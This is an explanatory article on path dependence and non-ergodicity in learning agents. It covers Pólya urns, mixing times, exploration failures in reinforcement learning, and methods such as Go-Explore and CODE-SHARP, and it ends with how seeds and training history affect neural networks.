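# Path-dependent skill acquisition and non-ergodic exploration in learning agents

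## What does it mean for a learner to be path-dependent or non-ergodic?

Learning systems acquire some abilities only after they have acquired others. A child who cannot add will not learn to multiply in any useful amount of time, and a program that is learning a video game cannot practise the second level until it can finish the first. So a learner's history affects what it can learn next, and two copies of the same learner may diverge early and end up with different abilities. The term *path dependence* comes mainly from economic history and concerns how past events influence later ones. *Ergodicity* comes from nineteenth-century physics and concerns when an average over many cases can safely be applied to a single case. Path dependence and non-ergodicity are different properties and cause different errors in forecasts, though people often treat them as the same.

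### The learner and its states

A learning agent is a system that acts, observes what follows and changes its behaviour in response. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents most directly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard set-up. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a reward, a number that signals how good the action was. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, and learning means changing that rule.

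Reward is a narrow measure of what an agent can do. A skill is something a learner can do reliably enough to test, and the learner's repertoire is the set of skills it has at a given time. Some skills are prerequisites, meaning that the learner cannot realistically pick up some further skill without them. A run is one history of one learner from its start.

A state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, but people who write about learning agents use the phrase for at least three different sets. They may mean states of the environment, such as the rooms of a building or the positions on a chessboard. They may mean settings of the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Or they may mean repertoires, the combinations of skills an agent could have. Thirty skills, each present or absent, give more than a billion repertoires. A claim about one of these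 spaces need not hold in another. For example, a robot can wander through every room of a building for years without learning to open a drawer or adding any other skill to its repertoire. Similarly, two networks with quite different weights can pass exactly the same tests.

### Two averages

Suppose an agent with a fixed policy starts the same task many times over, and someone records the reward at every step of every run. There are two natural ways to average the records. The ensemble average stops the clock at one step and averages across the runs. The time average follows a single run and averages along it for as long as it lasts. A process is ergodic when the two agree in almost every run, where "almost" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Writing $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of run $i$, the definition in Baumann and colleagues amounts to

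$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)} \qquad \text{for every step } t \text{ and almost every run } i.$$

This condition is strict because it must hold even at the first step, before the process has had time to settle. Baumann and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, which compares the averages only after a long time. They prove that a process with finitely many states and unchanging transition probabilities is ergodic in this weaker sense if all runs end up moving among the same set of states and if a technical condition excluding rigid cycles holds. The starting state then makes no difference in the long run.

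The smallest non-ergodic example has two rooms. From a start state, the learner enters room A or room B with equal probability and can never leave. Room A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and room B gives 0. At any step after the first, half the runs are receiving 1 and half are receiving 0, so the ensemble average is 0.5. The time average is 1 in a run that entered A and 0 in a run that entered B, so a forecast of 0.5 for the next run matches the ensemble average but is always off by 0.5.

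Each of the rooms is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the learner cannot leave after entering. But traps alone do not produce this permanent disagreement. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving its first hundred trips and is certain to be destroyed eventually, so its time average is zero.

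Baumann and colleagues treat unrecoverable states like this one as a way for ergodicity to fail. By the strict formula it does fail, since the ensemble average is well above zero early on. But the ensemble average also falls to zero eventually, once all the robots are wrecked, and the two averages then agree. In the two-room example they never agree, because the runs end in different places. This second kind of failure is the one that matters for what a learner ends up able to do.

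### Pólya's urn

In the two-room example, a single coin flip determines everything. Real histories of learning look more like an accumulation of small accidents, and the standard model for that is Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour, and we repeat this forever.

The share of red fluctuates at first and then settles. The main result, given in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), is that the share converges with probability one to a random limit, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A run is as likely to settle between 10% and 20% red as between 50% and 60%. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand this, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in".

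The calculation behind it is short. The chance of any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds in it is

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever order the reds and blues come in. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such orders, so the chance of getting exactly $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$, the same for every $k$ from 0 to $n$. After two draws, for instance, two reds, two blues and one of each all have probability one third. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states the same fact for every step of the process, and the limit inherits it.

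Averaged over many urns, the share of red is one half at every step. Within one urn, the long-run frequency of red draws equals the share that urn happened to settle on. The urn is therefore non-ergodic, much like the two rooms, except that its share of red can settle at any value between zero and one, and a blue draw always remains possible. The effect of a single draw shrinks as the urn fills. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a draw moves it by less than a thousandth.

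Not every process in which success breeds success scatters its runs in this way. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds many balls of the drawn colour and a few of the other. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, every run ends at half red and half blue. The strength of the reinforcement matters too. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to a function of the number of balls it has. In Pólya's urn, that function is the number itself. If it is the square of the number, the condition in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* implies that one colour eventually stops being drawn. If it is the square root, the colours end up with equal shares. A learner that practises most what it already does best has this kind of feedback, but it could resemble any of these urns.

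### Nonstationarity, non-ergodicity and path dependence

*Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Li, 2026), a theoretical paper on what a learner should keep in memory, separates three difficulties that are often treated as one.

A process is nonstationary when its probabilities change over time. An agent that controls a building's heating faces one set of probabilities in January and another in July. But every copy of the agent goes through the same seasons, so their averages over whole years can still agree, and the order in which each copy learned things need not matter.

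Non-ergodicity can occur even when the rules of the environment never change. Baumann and colleagues imagine deploying the delivery robot in either a small town or a big city. Suppose the only difference is that trips take longer in the city. Robots in the two places will then have different long-run average scores, though nothing the city robot did earlier caused its lower score. In Li's terms, this is a stationary mixture with a persistent hidden component. Baumann and colleagues point out that training on the average of the two places may even produce a policy that suits neither.

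*Path Dependence*, Puffert's encyclopedia entry on economic history, defines the term as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes "rather than simply on current conditions". For a learner, this means that the order of earlier events changes what happens, or what can be learned, later. One of Li's examples shows that this effect can be hidden at first. A learner has stored two facts, U and V, and its present task requires only U. One copy of the learner erases V to save memory, and another keeps it. The copies behave identically now, but if a later task requires V and no new observation can reveal it, only the second copy can adapt. If the demand for V had come before the erasure, both copies would have met it.

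This path dependence need not last. If V turns up again in the learner's experience, the first copy catches up. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) makes the general point that history may affect individual outcomes without affecting where the process ends up. In its "Balancing Process", each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. Past draws change the odds at every step, but every run tends towards equal proportions of the two colours.

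David and Page classify Pólya's urn differently. David (2005), in *Path Dependence*, characterises random path-dependent processes as "non-ergodic" and includes the urn among them. Page objects that the next draw depends only on how many balls of each colour have come up, not on their order. Three reds and then a blue leave the urn in the same condition as a blue and then three reds. He reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which order can matter, and calls the urn "phat-dependent", an anagram. Page's stricter usage suits learners better because an experimenter can test whether the order of a curriculum matters in addition to its contents, and the looser usage obscures that question.

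We also cannot infer history's influence from records of the urn's draws alone, however many we have. Pemantle uses a classical theorem of de Finetti to show that, because the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability, once we fix the urn's eventual share of red at some value $p$, the draws look exactly like independent tosses of a coin that lands red with probability $p$. So a set of urns shaped by their early draws produces the same statistics as a set of coins whose biases somebody picked at random beforehand. To tell them apart, one would have to intervene, say by adding extra red balls to some urns early on and checking whether later draws change.

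### What "non-ergodic agent" could mean

Li warns that ergodicity, in the literal sense, is a property of a stationary process or an invariant model, whereas an adaptive agent may generate a nonstationary process because its behaviour changes as it learns. The phrase "nonergodic agent" therefore has no literal meaning until somebody specifies the invariant model: a state space, a fixed rule for moving between states, and a probability distribution over the states that the rule leaves unchanged.

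The two rooms pass this test. Once the learner has left the start state, any division of the probability between A and B never changes, and the model splits into two separate parts. A neural network in training may also pass if the data source and training algorithm stay fixed and the "state" includes the weights and everything else the algorithm carries from step to step. The repertoire is a worse candidate. Two learners can have the same repertoire but different weights, so their current skills don't determine their odds of learning something later. And if a learner keeps adding skills without limit and never loses any, it never returns to an earlier repertoire, so no distribution over repertoires can stay constant. "Non-ergodic" is then at best a loose way of saying that separate runs end up with different skills.

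Whether a process counts as path-dependent also depends on how we define its state. Page notes that any history-dependent process depends only on its current state if we define that state as the entire history, so he requires a finite, fixed set of states to keep the distinction meaningful. A learner may look path-dependent to someone who can see only its test results but not to someone who can see its weights.

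### Stuck for good, or not out yet

A learner that has stayed in one region for a long time may be unable to leave, or it may just need more time. The difference matters because of the ergodic theorem, which Page states for processes with finitely many states, fixed transition rules and some route, however improbable, from every state to every other. Such a process has a single long-run distribution of outcomes, which does not depend on its early history. But Page adds that the set of states can be so large that the process takes too long to reach this equilibrium for the prediction to be meaningful.

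University of Waterloo's *Random Walks, Mixing Time* defines the mixing time as the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting distribution, the process's distribution is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of its long-run distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each state.

If a door connects the two rooms and the learner crosses it with probability $q$ at each step, then the distance after $t$ steps is $\tfrac12(1-2q)^t$ for a learner that starts in A. The distance falls to a quarter after 347 steps if $q$ is one in a thousand, after about 347,000 steps if $q$ is one in a million, and never if there is no door.

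Suppose a forecaster has watched many runs for 1,000 steps each. With the one-in-a-million door, 99.9% of the runs have never changed rooms, so the records look almost the same as those from the sealed rooms, where half the runs average 1 and the other half average 0. The two models also give almost the same forecast for a run in room B over the next 10,000 steps, because its chance of crossing in that time is about 1% with the door and zero without it. Over many millions of steps, the forecasts become completely different, because a run in the sealed room B never earns anything, while a run that can cross drifts towards an average of 0.5. More random exploration, or anything else that makes crossing more likely, gets it there sooner.

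Page observes that proving a process non-ergodic is harder than it sounds, because it requires showing that some state can *never* be reached from some other. A finite experiment cannot establish this without an argument about the mechanism, for example that the robot has been wrecked or that the only record of V has been erased.

All of this assumes that someone can list the states in advance, which is often doubtful for skills. The *adjacent possible* is everything one step away from what already exists. For a learner, that means the skills it could learn next from its present repertoire, and each new skill may bring others within reach. *Open-ended learning* keeps producing new skills without a fixed list of tasks. An open-ended learner therefore lacks the finite set of states that Page's theorem assumes, and there is no guarantee that it will approach a long-run distribution.

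## Why does a learning agent reach only a small part of what it could learn?

Even if somebody could list every skill in advance, a learner would try only a tiny share of the possible repertoires. With 300 skills, each present or absent, there are $2^{300}$ repertoires, or about $10^{90}$. A billion learners that each switched to a new repertoire every second for a billion years would try about $3 \times 10^{25}$. A learner that gains one skill at a time and never loses any passes through at most 301 repertoires. So no run can sample repertoires evenly, however long it lasts.

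### What prerequisites do to the count

Prerequisites rule out most repertoires. Twenty skills with no prerequisites allow $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, repertoires. If the skills form a single chain, in which each skill is the prerequisite of the next, only 21 repertoires are possible, because the learner must acquire the skills in order and can have any number from 0 to 20. If the skills form two independent chains of ten, the learner can be at any of 11 points on each, which gives $11 \times 11 = 121$ repertoires.

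In the single chain, every run learns the skills in the same order, so runs differ only in how far along they are. Two chains of ten skills each allow 184,756 different orders, and a run that has learned ten skills may have any of 11 repertoires, from all of one chain to all of the other. But runs that keep learning for long enough all end up with the same 20 skills. Prerequisites alone can therefore make a learner slow and its early repertoire a matter of chance, but they don't explain why it would stop learning permanently.

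A learner can complete a chain of steps in a reasonable number of attempts only if it keeps what it has learned. Suppose a door opens after the right sequence of six actions, with 10 actions to choose from at each step. A learner that guesses whole sequences at random needs about $10^6$ attempts on average. If it learns whether each action was right immediately after taking it, and remembers the result, it needs about 10 attempts per step, or 60 in total. With $b$ actions and $n$ steps, the number of attempts falls from about $b^n$ to about $bn$.

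This saving depends on how reliably the learner can repeat the earlier steps. If every attempt starts from the beginning and each learned step works 90% of the time, the expected number of attempts rises from 60 to about 79. If each step works half the time, the expected number is 630. The learner also needs feedback along the way. If the only signal is the door opening, it can't tell which actions to remember until it gets all six right in the same attempt.

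### How exploration stalls

In research on exploration, "state" means the condition of the environment, such as a position in a maze, not the agent's repertoire of skills. Four mechanisms keep agents from reaching more of these states and learning the skills that depend on them.

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from data that its own policy collects. A language model that trains on its own attempts at a problem also generates its own data. By contrast, people usually gather an image classifier's training pictures beforehand, so its early mistakes don't affect which pictures it sees later. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, point out that when an agent collects its own data, locally optimal behaviour can reinforce itself and prevent the agent from finding anything better.

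In the Atari game Pitfall, early penalties can teach an agent to stop exploring. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the game has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, while many actions make the player lose a few points. An agent that moves at random early in training mostly loses points. Training then makes it move less, so it collects less data from other rooms and becomes even less likely to find a reward. Agents trained with standard algorithms ended up standing still or moving back and forth near the start.

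An agent can also fail without any such discouragement, because it never completes the long chain of prerequisites for a reward. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for complete success. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and it received no reward in a billion frames. Such an agent has plenty of data, but every action has earned zero, so it has no basis for choosing to reach for the object rather than wave the arm about.

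The usual way to encourage exploration is to give the agent an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for something other than the task itself, most often for reaching unfamiliar states. But the bonus for a place runs out as the agent gets used to it, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this can make the agent lose its way back to promising places, a problem they call *detachment*. They imagine an agent that starts each episode, or attempt, between two mazes. It happens to go west first and follows the bonuses about halfway through the west maze. Then by chance it tries the east maze, finds plenty of bonuses and explores all of it. By this time its network has probably forgotten the route through the west maze, because neural networks tend to lose old skills while they train on new ones. The bonuses along that route are also gone, so nothing leads the agent back to where it stopped exploring.

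They describe a related problem, *derailment*, in which the agent still knows the way to a promising state but rarely reaches it. Most algorithms add random variation to the agent's actions to help it discover new things. If one action in twenty is random, and any random action spoils the attempt, the agent completes a 100-action route about 0.6% of the time. Detachment and derailment were hypotheses about why intrinsic rewards had done poorly, and the two mazes are a thought experiment.

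Traps are the remaining mechanism that limits what an agent learns. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) considers a five-by-five maze with three trapping states. The agent's task is to learn the maze, so it has a reason to go everywhere, but doing so will eventually lead it into a trap, where it can learn nothing more about the rest of the maze.

In Loxley's solution, the agent takes the most informative action at each step but avoids actions that lead straight into a trap until a set time has passed. The smallest example has two states, one of them a trap, and gives the agent 20 steps. Under the best policy, the agent tries the harmless action for six steps, enters the trap on the seventh, and spends the remaining steps learning what it can there. The best action therefore depends on how much time has passed as well as on the state. However,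 Loxley finds this policy by simulating many candidates, including some that enter the trap too early. An agent with only one run and no simulator cannot search this way.

### Results in games with prerequisite trees

Crafter is a small survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its 22 achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with diamonds at the deepest level. For example, the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then needs stone, wood and a nearby table to make a stone pickaxe. Craftax-Classic is a much faster version of Crafter. The full Craftax adds dungeon levels inspired by NetHack, an older and very difficult computer game.

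Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, compared several methods on Craftax-Classic over five runs of 100 million steps each. Two earlier methods, ELLM (2023) and OMNI (2024), use a language model to suggest goals to the agent. Their agents had mean success rates of 39.8% and 39.2% over the 22 achievements, but medians of 8.1% and 15.8%, so each was good at some achievements but had low success rates on at least half. ELLM's agent mostly stayed with achievements that have few prerequisites, while OMNI's got as far as stone tools.

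Bornemann and colleagues' CODE-SHARP method stores each skill with its immediate prerequisites. A language model writes a short program for each skill, containing a test for success and a list of conditions, each linked to an earlier skill that can satisfy it. Suppose the agent's target is a stone pickaxe and it has wood but no stone. The program switches the target to mining stone, and if the agent has no wooden pickaxe either, to making one. The agent earns a reward for each skill it completes as it works back to the stone pickaxe. It therefore practises a new skill with all the prerequisites in place and has to learn only the last step, like the learner that opens the door in 60 attempts.

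The median success rate rose to 94.8% and the mean to 67.2%. The agents made iron swords and pickaxes in over 94% of attempts but mined diamonds in 16%. One run reached 39% on diamonds, so runs of the same method still differed widely at the deepest level of the tree.

Bornemann and colleagues also tried a flat version, in which each program lists all the prerequisites in a fixed order. Its mean was 44.2%. The comparison shows that the agent does better with guidance that adapts to its situation at every step, and that the language model makes more mistakes when it has to write out long lists. Because both versions used the same trained agent, the comparison doesn't show how much an agent would learn if it trained on flat lists from the start.

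Depth also mattered in a simulated kitchen, where the researchers wrote 98 household tasks and classified them by the number of sub-tasks involved. ELLM and OMNI succeeded on 0.9% and 2.9% of attempts at depth three, and never succeeded on deeper tasks. CODE-SHARP succeeded 34.2% of the time at depth three and 6.9% on deeper tasks. Storing the prerequisites helped a great deal, but success still fell steeply as the chains of sub-tasks got longer.

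A language model supplied these agents with the prerequisites. In Craftax-Classic, it took them from the game's source code. In the kitchen, it was given only the initial state and had to rely on prior knowledge of kitchens. Work on Minecraft, a much larger game of gathering and crafting, has often depended even more on human preparation. Bornemann and colleagues mention a programming interface with 13,000 lines of code and an agent that learned from 33 years of annotated human play. Success with that much help is weak evidence about how far an agent can get by exploring from scratch.

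Full Craftax has been much harder. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, May 2026) reports that no existing method had solved the game. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compared methods using five runs of a billion steps each. Its new algorithm, which has no exploration bonus, was competitive with versions of PPO that have one and better than PPO without one. So how an agent explores matters here, but it may not need an exploration bonus.

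Bornemann and colleagues also ran CODE-SHARP on the full game for two billion steps. It accumulated about 90 skills per run and scored 50.5 overall on four multi-stage test tasks, against 47.9 for an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task. It scored only 12.7 on the navigation task. The researchers kept the agent's health above a minimum throughout so that it wouldn't die early, which was sensible for studying skill discovery but removed a major obstacle that an ordinary player faces.

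### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest way to free a trapped agent is to return it to the start. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) measured how much this helps in a small grid world where an agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. With regular resets, the trained agent solved 12% of test tasks, but without them it solved none and often got stuck in corners or in areas without ingredients. These aren't traps in the strict sense, because the agent could have walked out, but its policy kept it there.

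A reset restores the environment but leaves the network's weights alone, so it cannot directly undo a bad habit. It also requires a simulator or a person who can put everything back. Co-Reyes and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the environment that could partly replace resets. One was change that happens regardless of what the agent does, such as deer wandering or vegetables sprouting in new places. All agents were tested in the original, static environment. Those trained without resets solved 70% of test tasks if their training environment changed and 0% if it was static. Agents trained with both change and resets solved 95%.

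A changing environment helps the agent learn more because it keeps putting the agent in new situations, even when its policy is poor. But too much change hurt performance, which was lower when random events had a probability of 0.5 per step than when the probability was 0.1. Change also helps only if it is useful and happens before the agent does itself permanent damage.

A second property was early help. In a hunting task, the researchers added some tame deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only the difficult deer remained, so the environment provided a curriculum without anyone altering the reward. An exploration bonus alone did not fully replace these changes, since an agent with one still struggled on a task that involved making an axe from wood and metal.

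Go-Explore addresses detachment and derailment by keeping a record of where the agent has been. The program groups similar states into cells, for instance by shrinking each frame of the game to a coarse grey image, and stores the best known route to each cell in an archive. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns the agent to that cell without any random exploration on the way.
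3. It explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Ecoffet and colleagues report that their algorithm scored an average of 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm at the time under the same test conditions and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing, theirs scored 6,954. The robot arm learned to put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

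These versions return to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which also undoes any otherwise irreversible actions the agent has taken since. A real robot can't do this, so the researchers built another version that learns a policy for getting back. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, though its cells in that test were defined using knowledge of the game, such as the agent's room and the keys it held. Any version needs a way to decide which states count as different. If the cells are too coarse, new places fall into cells already in the archive, and if they are too fine, the archive becomes unmanageably large.

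*Goal exploration* gives the agent many goals instead of one. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that set their own goals, favour those on which they are currently improving, and use what happened in each attempt to learn about other goals too. A robot that tries to push an object to the right but knocks it to the left has still learned something about pushing to the left. The agents learned to control a target object far more efficiently when they could explore several objects than when they could practise only on that one. The method requires the agent to score any attempt against any goal, so it needs a description of the relevant features of the world, such as the position of each object. Either people supply this description or the agent learns it.

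Matthews and colleagues applied the same idea to full Craftax, where they defined 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. An ordinary agent learns only about the goal it is pursuing, and it learns little from the many episodes in which it fails. Their method, LEO, updates the agent's estimates for all 512 goals at every step.

A standard network trained alone never learned to collect coal. When the researchers trained one alongside a LEO network, the LEO network learned to collect coal early but badly, and the standard network learned to do it well from those occasional successes. The data had always contained information relevant to collecting coal, but the standard method could not use it. On Craftax-Classic, which has 136 mostly easier goals, plain PPO did fairly well without a LEO network. LEO needs a finite list of goals and an automatic test for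 each one, so it cannot by itself produce goals outside that list.

### Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, aim at ergodic exploration directly. Many algorithms encourage exploration by making an agent's actions more random, but random actions need not lead to varied experience. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random falls over and stays where it is. The researchers instead reward variety in the agent's path through the states of its environment. The agent's policy $\pi$ should maximise

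$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left( r(x_t,u_t)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\log\det \mathbf{C}[x_t]\right)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action and $r$ is the ordinary reward. The matrix $\mathbf{C}[x_t]$ describes how the agent's state varies over a short time after it passes through $x_t$. Its determinant is large when the path can spread out in every direction and close to zero when there is even one direction in which the agent hardly moves. The number $\alpha$ sets how much this variety counts relative to the reward.

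The main theorem on single runs assumes that some algorithm can find near-optimal policies for this objective with high probability and a reasonable amount of data. If so, the process that the policy generates is ergodic, and a single run eventually does as well as an ensemble of runs. In a test with a simulated three-link swimmer, ten runs from different random starts performed almost identically, whereas runs of a method that differed only in lacking the extra term varied a lot.

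The guarantee fails when some changes of state are irreversible. The paper's example is a simulated four-legged "ant" that can flip onto its back and be unable to get up. When each ant had to learn in one continuous run, results varied more between runs, although the method still beat the two alternatives tested. The proof also doesn't cover the neural networks that real agents use, and the guaranteed result may take a long time to appear if the process mixes slowly. Even where the theorem holds, it is about how a trained agent moves through the states of its environment, so it doesn't imply that two learners will end up with the same set of skills.

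### Why visiting more states need not mean learning more skills

Most of these remedies aim to make an agent explore more of its environment, but an agent can do that without gaining a skill, like the robot that wandered through every room of a building. In Craftax, an agent could do this forever, because the game generates a new world for every episode and, as Matthews and colleagues note, the agent never sees the same observation twice.

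The swimmer shows that pursuing coverage can even make an agent worse at its task. It swam better as Berrueta and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 100. Above 100, varied movement took priority over the task, and the swimmer swam badly.

Go-Explore separates coverage from skill most clearly, because it produces them in different phases. In the exploration phase, it found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. But each route was a fixed list of actions for a simulator without randomness, so a small disturbance could make it useless. For the 11 hardest games, the researchers then trained a network to imitate the routes under random disturbances, and only this second phase produced a skill, meaning a policy that worked reliably.

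The kind of bonus therefore matters. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview of agents that set their own goals, distinguishes knowledge-based from competence-based motivation. A knowledge-based bonus typically rewards novelty or surprise, while a competence-based one rewards getting better at a goal, which is closer to rewarding skill. Results also differ between exploration bonuses. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested a bonus called C-TeC on Craftax-Classic with no task reward, and its agents unlocked more achievements than agents trained with any of three established bonuses for novelty or surprise.

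Even exploring an environment completely would not be enough for an agent to learn a skill that the environment never requires. Jiang and colleagues argue that a fixed simulator, however large, can provide only the experiences its designers built into it.

Skills do widen coverage, however. In the robot-arm experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent with a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells. It had 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase but found only a fraction of the cells and never earned the task reward. The agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, and it could not reach most of the remaining cells, including all the rewarded ones, without grasping the object. In the version of Go-Explore that learns a policy, exploring with that policy found over four times as many cells as taking random actions, and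 the advantage grew as the policy improved.

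## How much does training history shape what a neural network ends up able to do?

Reinforcement learning agents can diverge because each one gathers its own data. Most other neural networks train on a fixed dataset, so two runs usually see the same examples. Their results can still differ because training involves chance. A program first sets the network's weights to random values (its *initialization*). It then feeds in the examples in small batches, normally in a new random order on each pass through the data (an *epoch*). After each batch, an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *seed*, a number that starts the program's random number generator, determines all these random choices.

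Two training runs can produce networks that differ in their weights, in their predictions on single cases, or in their abilities. Networks with different weights can behave identically, since swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Two networks can also disagree about particular photographs while getting equally many right overall. Neither difference necessarily means that the networks have different abilities. Differences in ability take the most computation to study because they require many complete training runs.

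### A single changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how easily two runs separate in the space of network weights. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly and continued training both versions on identical batches in identical order. They then computed the *loss barrier* between the two. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two sets of trained weights and $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, the barrier is

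$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big].$$

Researchers can test whether two networks have settled in the same low-error region of weight space by blending their weights and measuring how much worse the blend does than the networks themselves. A gap near zero means they share a region, while a large gap means they have settled in different ones.

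As in Pólya's urn, the earliest changes had the largest effect. Changing one weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a high barrier, but the same kind of change had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers. The two runs had therefore probably learned different functions, and their internal responses to the same images also differed. The title's comparison with chaos theory is loose, because small differences grow exponentially in the simplest mathematical model of a chaotic system, and here neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew that way.

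Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested how a tiny change to a network affects its predictions on individual images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001, then trained the altered network and an unaltered copy for 128 epochs. The two disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Almost all the disagreement between runs therefore comes from how sensitive training is to small changes, and a new initialization or data order causes hardly more disagreement than one altered weight.

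### Different mistakes, similar accuracy

Jordan also trained the same network 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. To find out whether the higher-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so they had mostly been lucky with the images in the first half.

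The explanation is that a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. We can use this to separate luck from ability. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and let $n$ be the number of test images. If mistakes were completely independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs would be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences between the networks:

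$$\text{variance in true accuracy} \;\approx\; \text{variance in test accuracy} \;-\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, and it would be 0.145 if errors on different images were independent. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. The networks are therefore practically equal at the task, even though they disagree on one image in twenty.

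Among almost 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points. There were therefore no large blocks of images that a network tended to get all right or all wrong, as there would be if one network were good at cats and another at lorries despite their equal averages.

Jordan found real differences in ability between networks after only four epochs of training, when true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, but the weaker networks caught up with longer training. Differences also appeared when the test images were unlike the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. With the larger spread, a group of 50 networks will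 typically contain two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a full point.

The largest differences came from BERT, an early language model that exists in two sizes. Jordan *fine-tuned* both trained models, continuing their training on the narrower task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Runs of the larger model therefore differed in ability even on the task they had trained for.

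### The order in which networks learn

Comparing networks only at the end of training could hide differences in how they learned, so Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) examined predictions throughout training in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained groups of networks from different seeds, including 27 on ImageNet, and calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly at each epoch. If the networks had learned independently, most of these shares would have been close to the average accuracy. Instead, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, meaning that at any stage nearly all the networks got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. Networks also rarely began misclassifying an image they had learned, so they were learning the images in much the same order.

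Networks learned the images in the same order even when the initialization, the training algorithm or the size of the network changed, and even when they trained on separate samples of the data. More powerful designs first learned the images that weaker designs learned, then learned others. Hacohen and colleagues could not find any real dataset on which networks learned in different orders.

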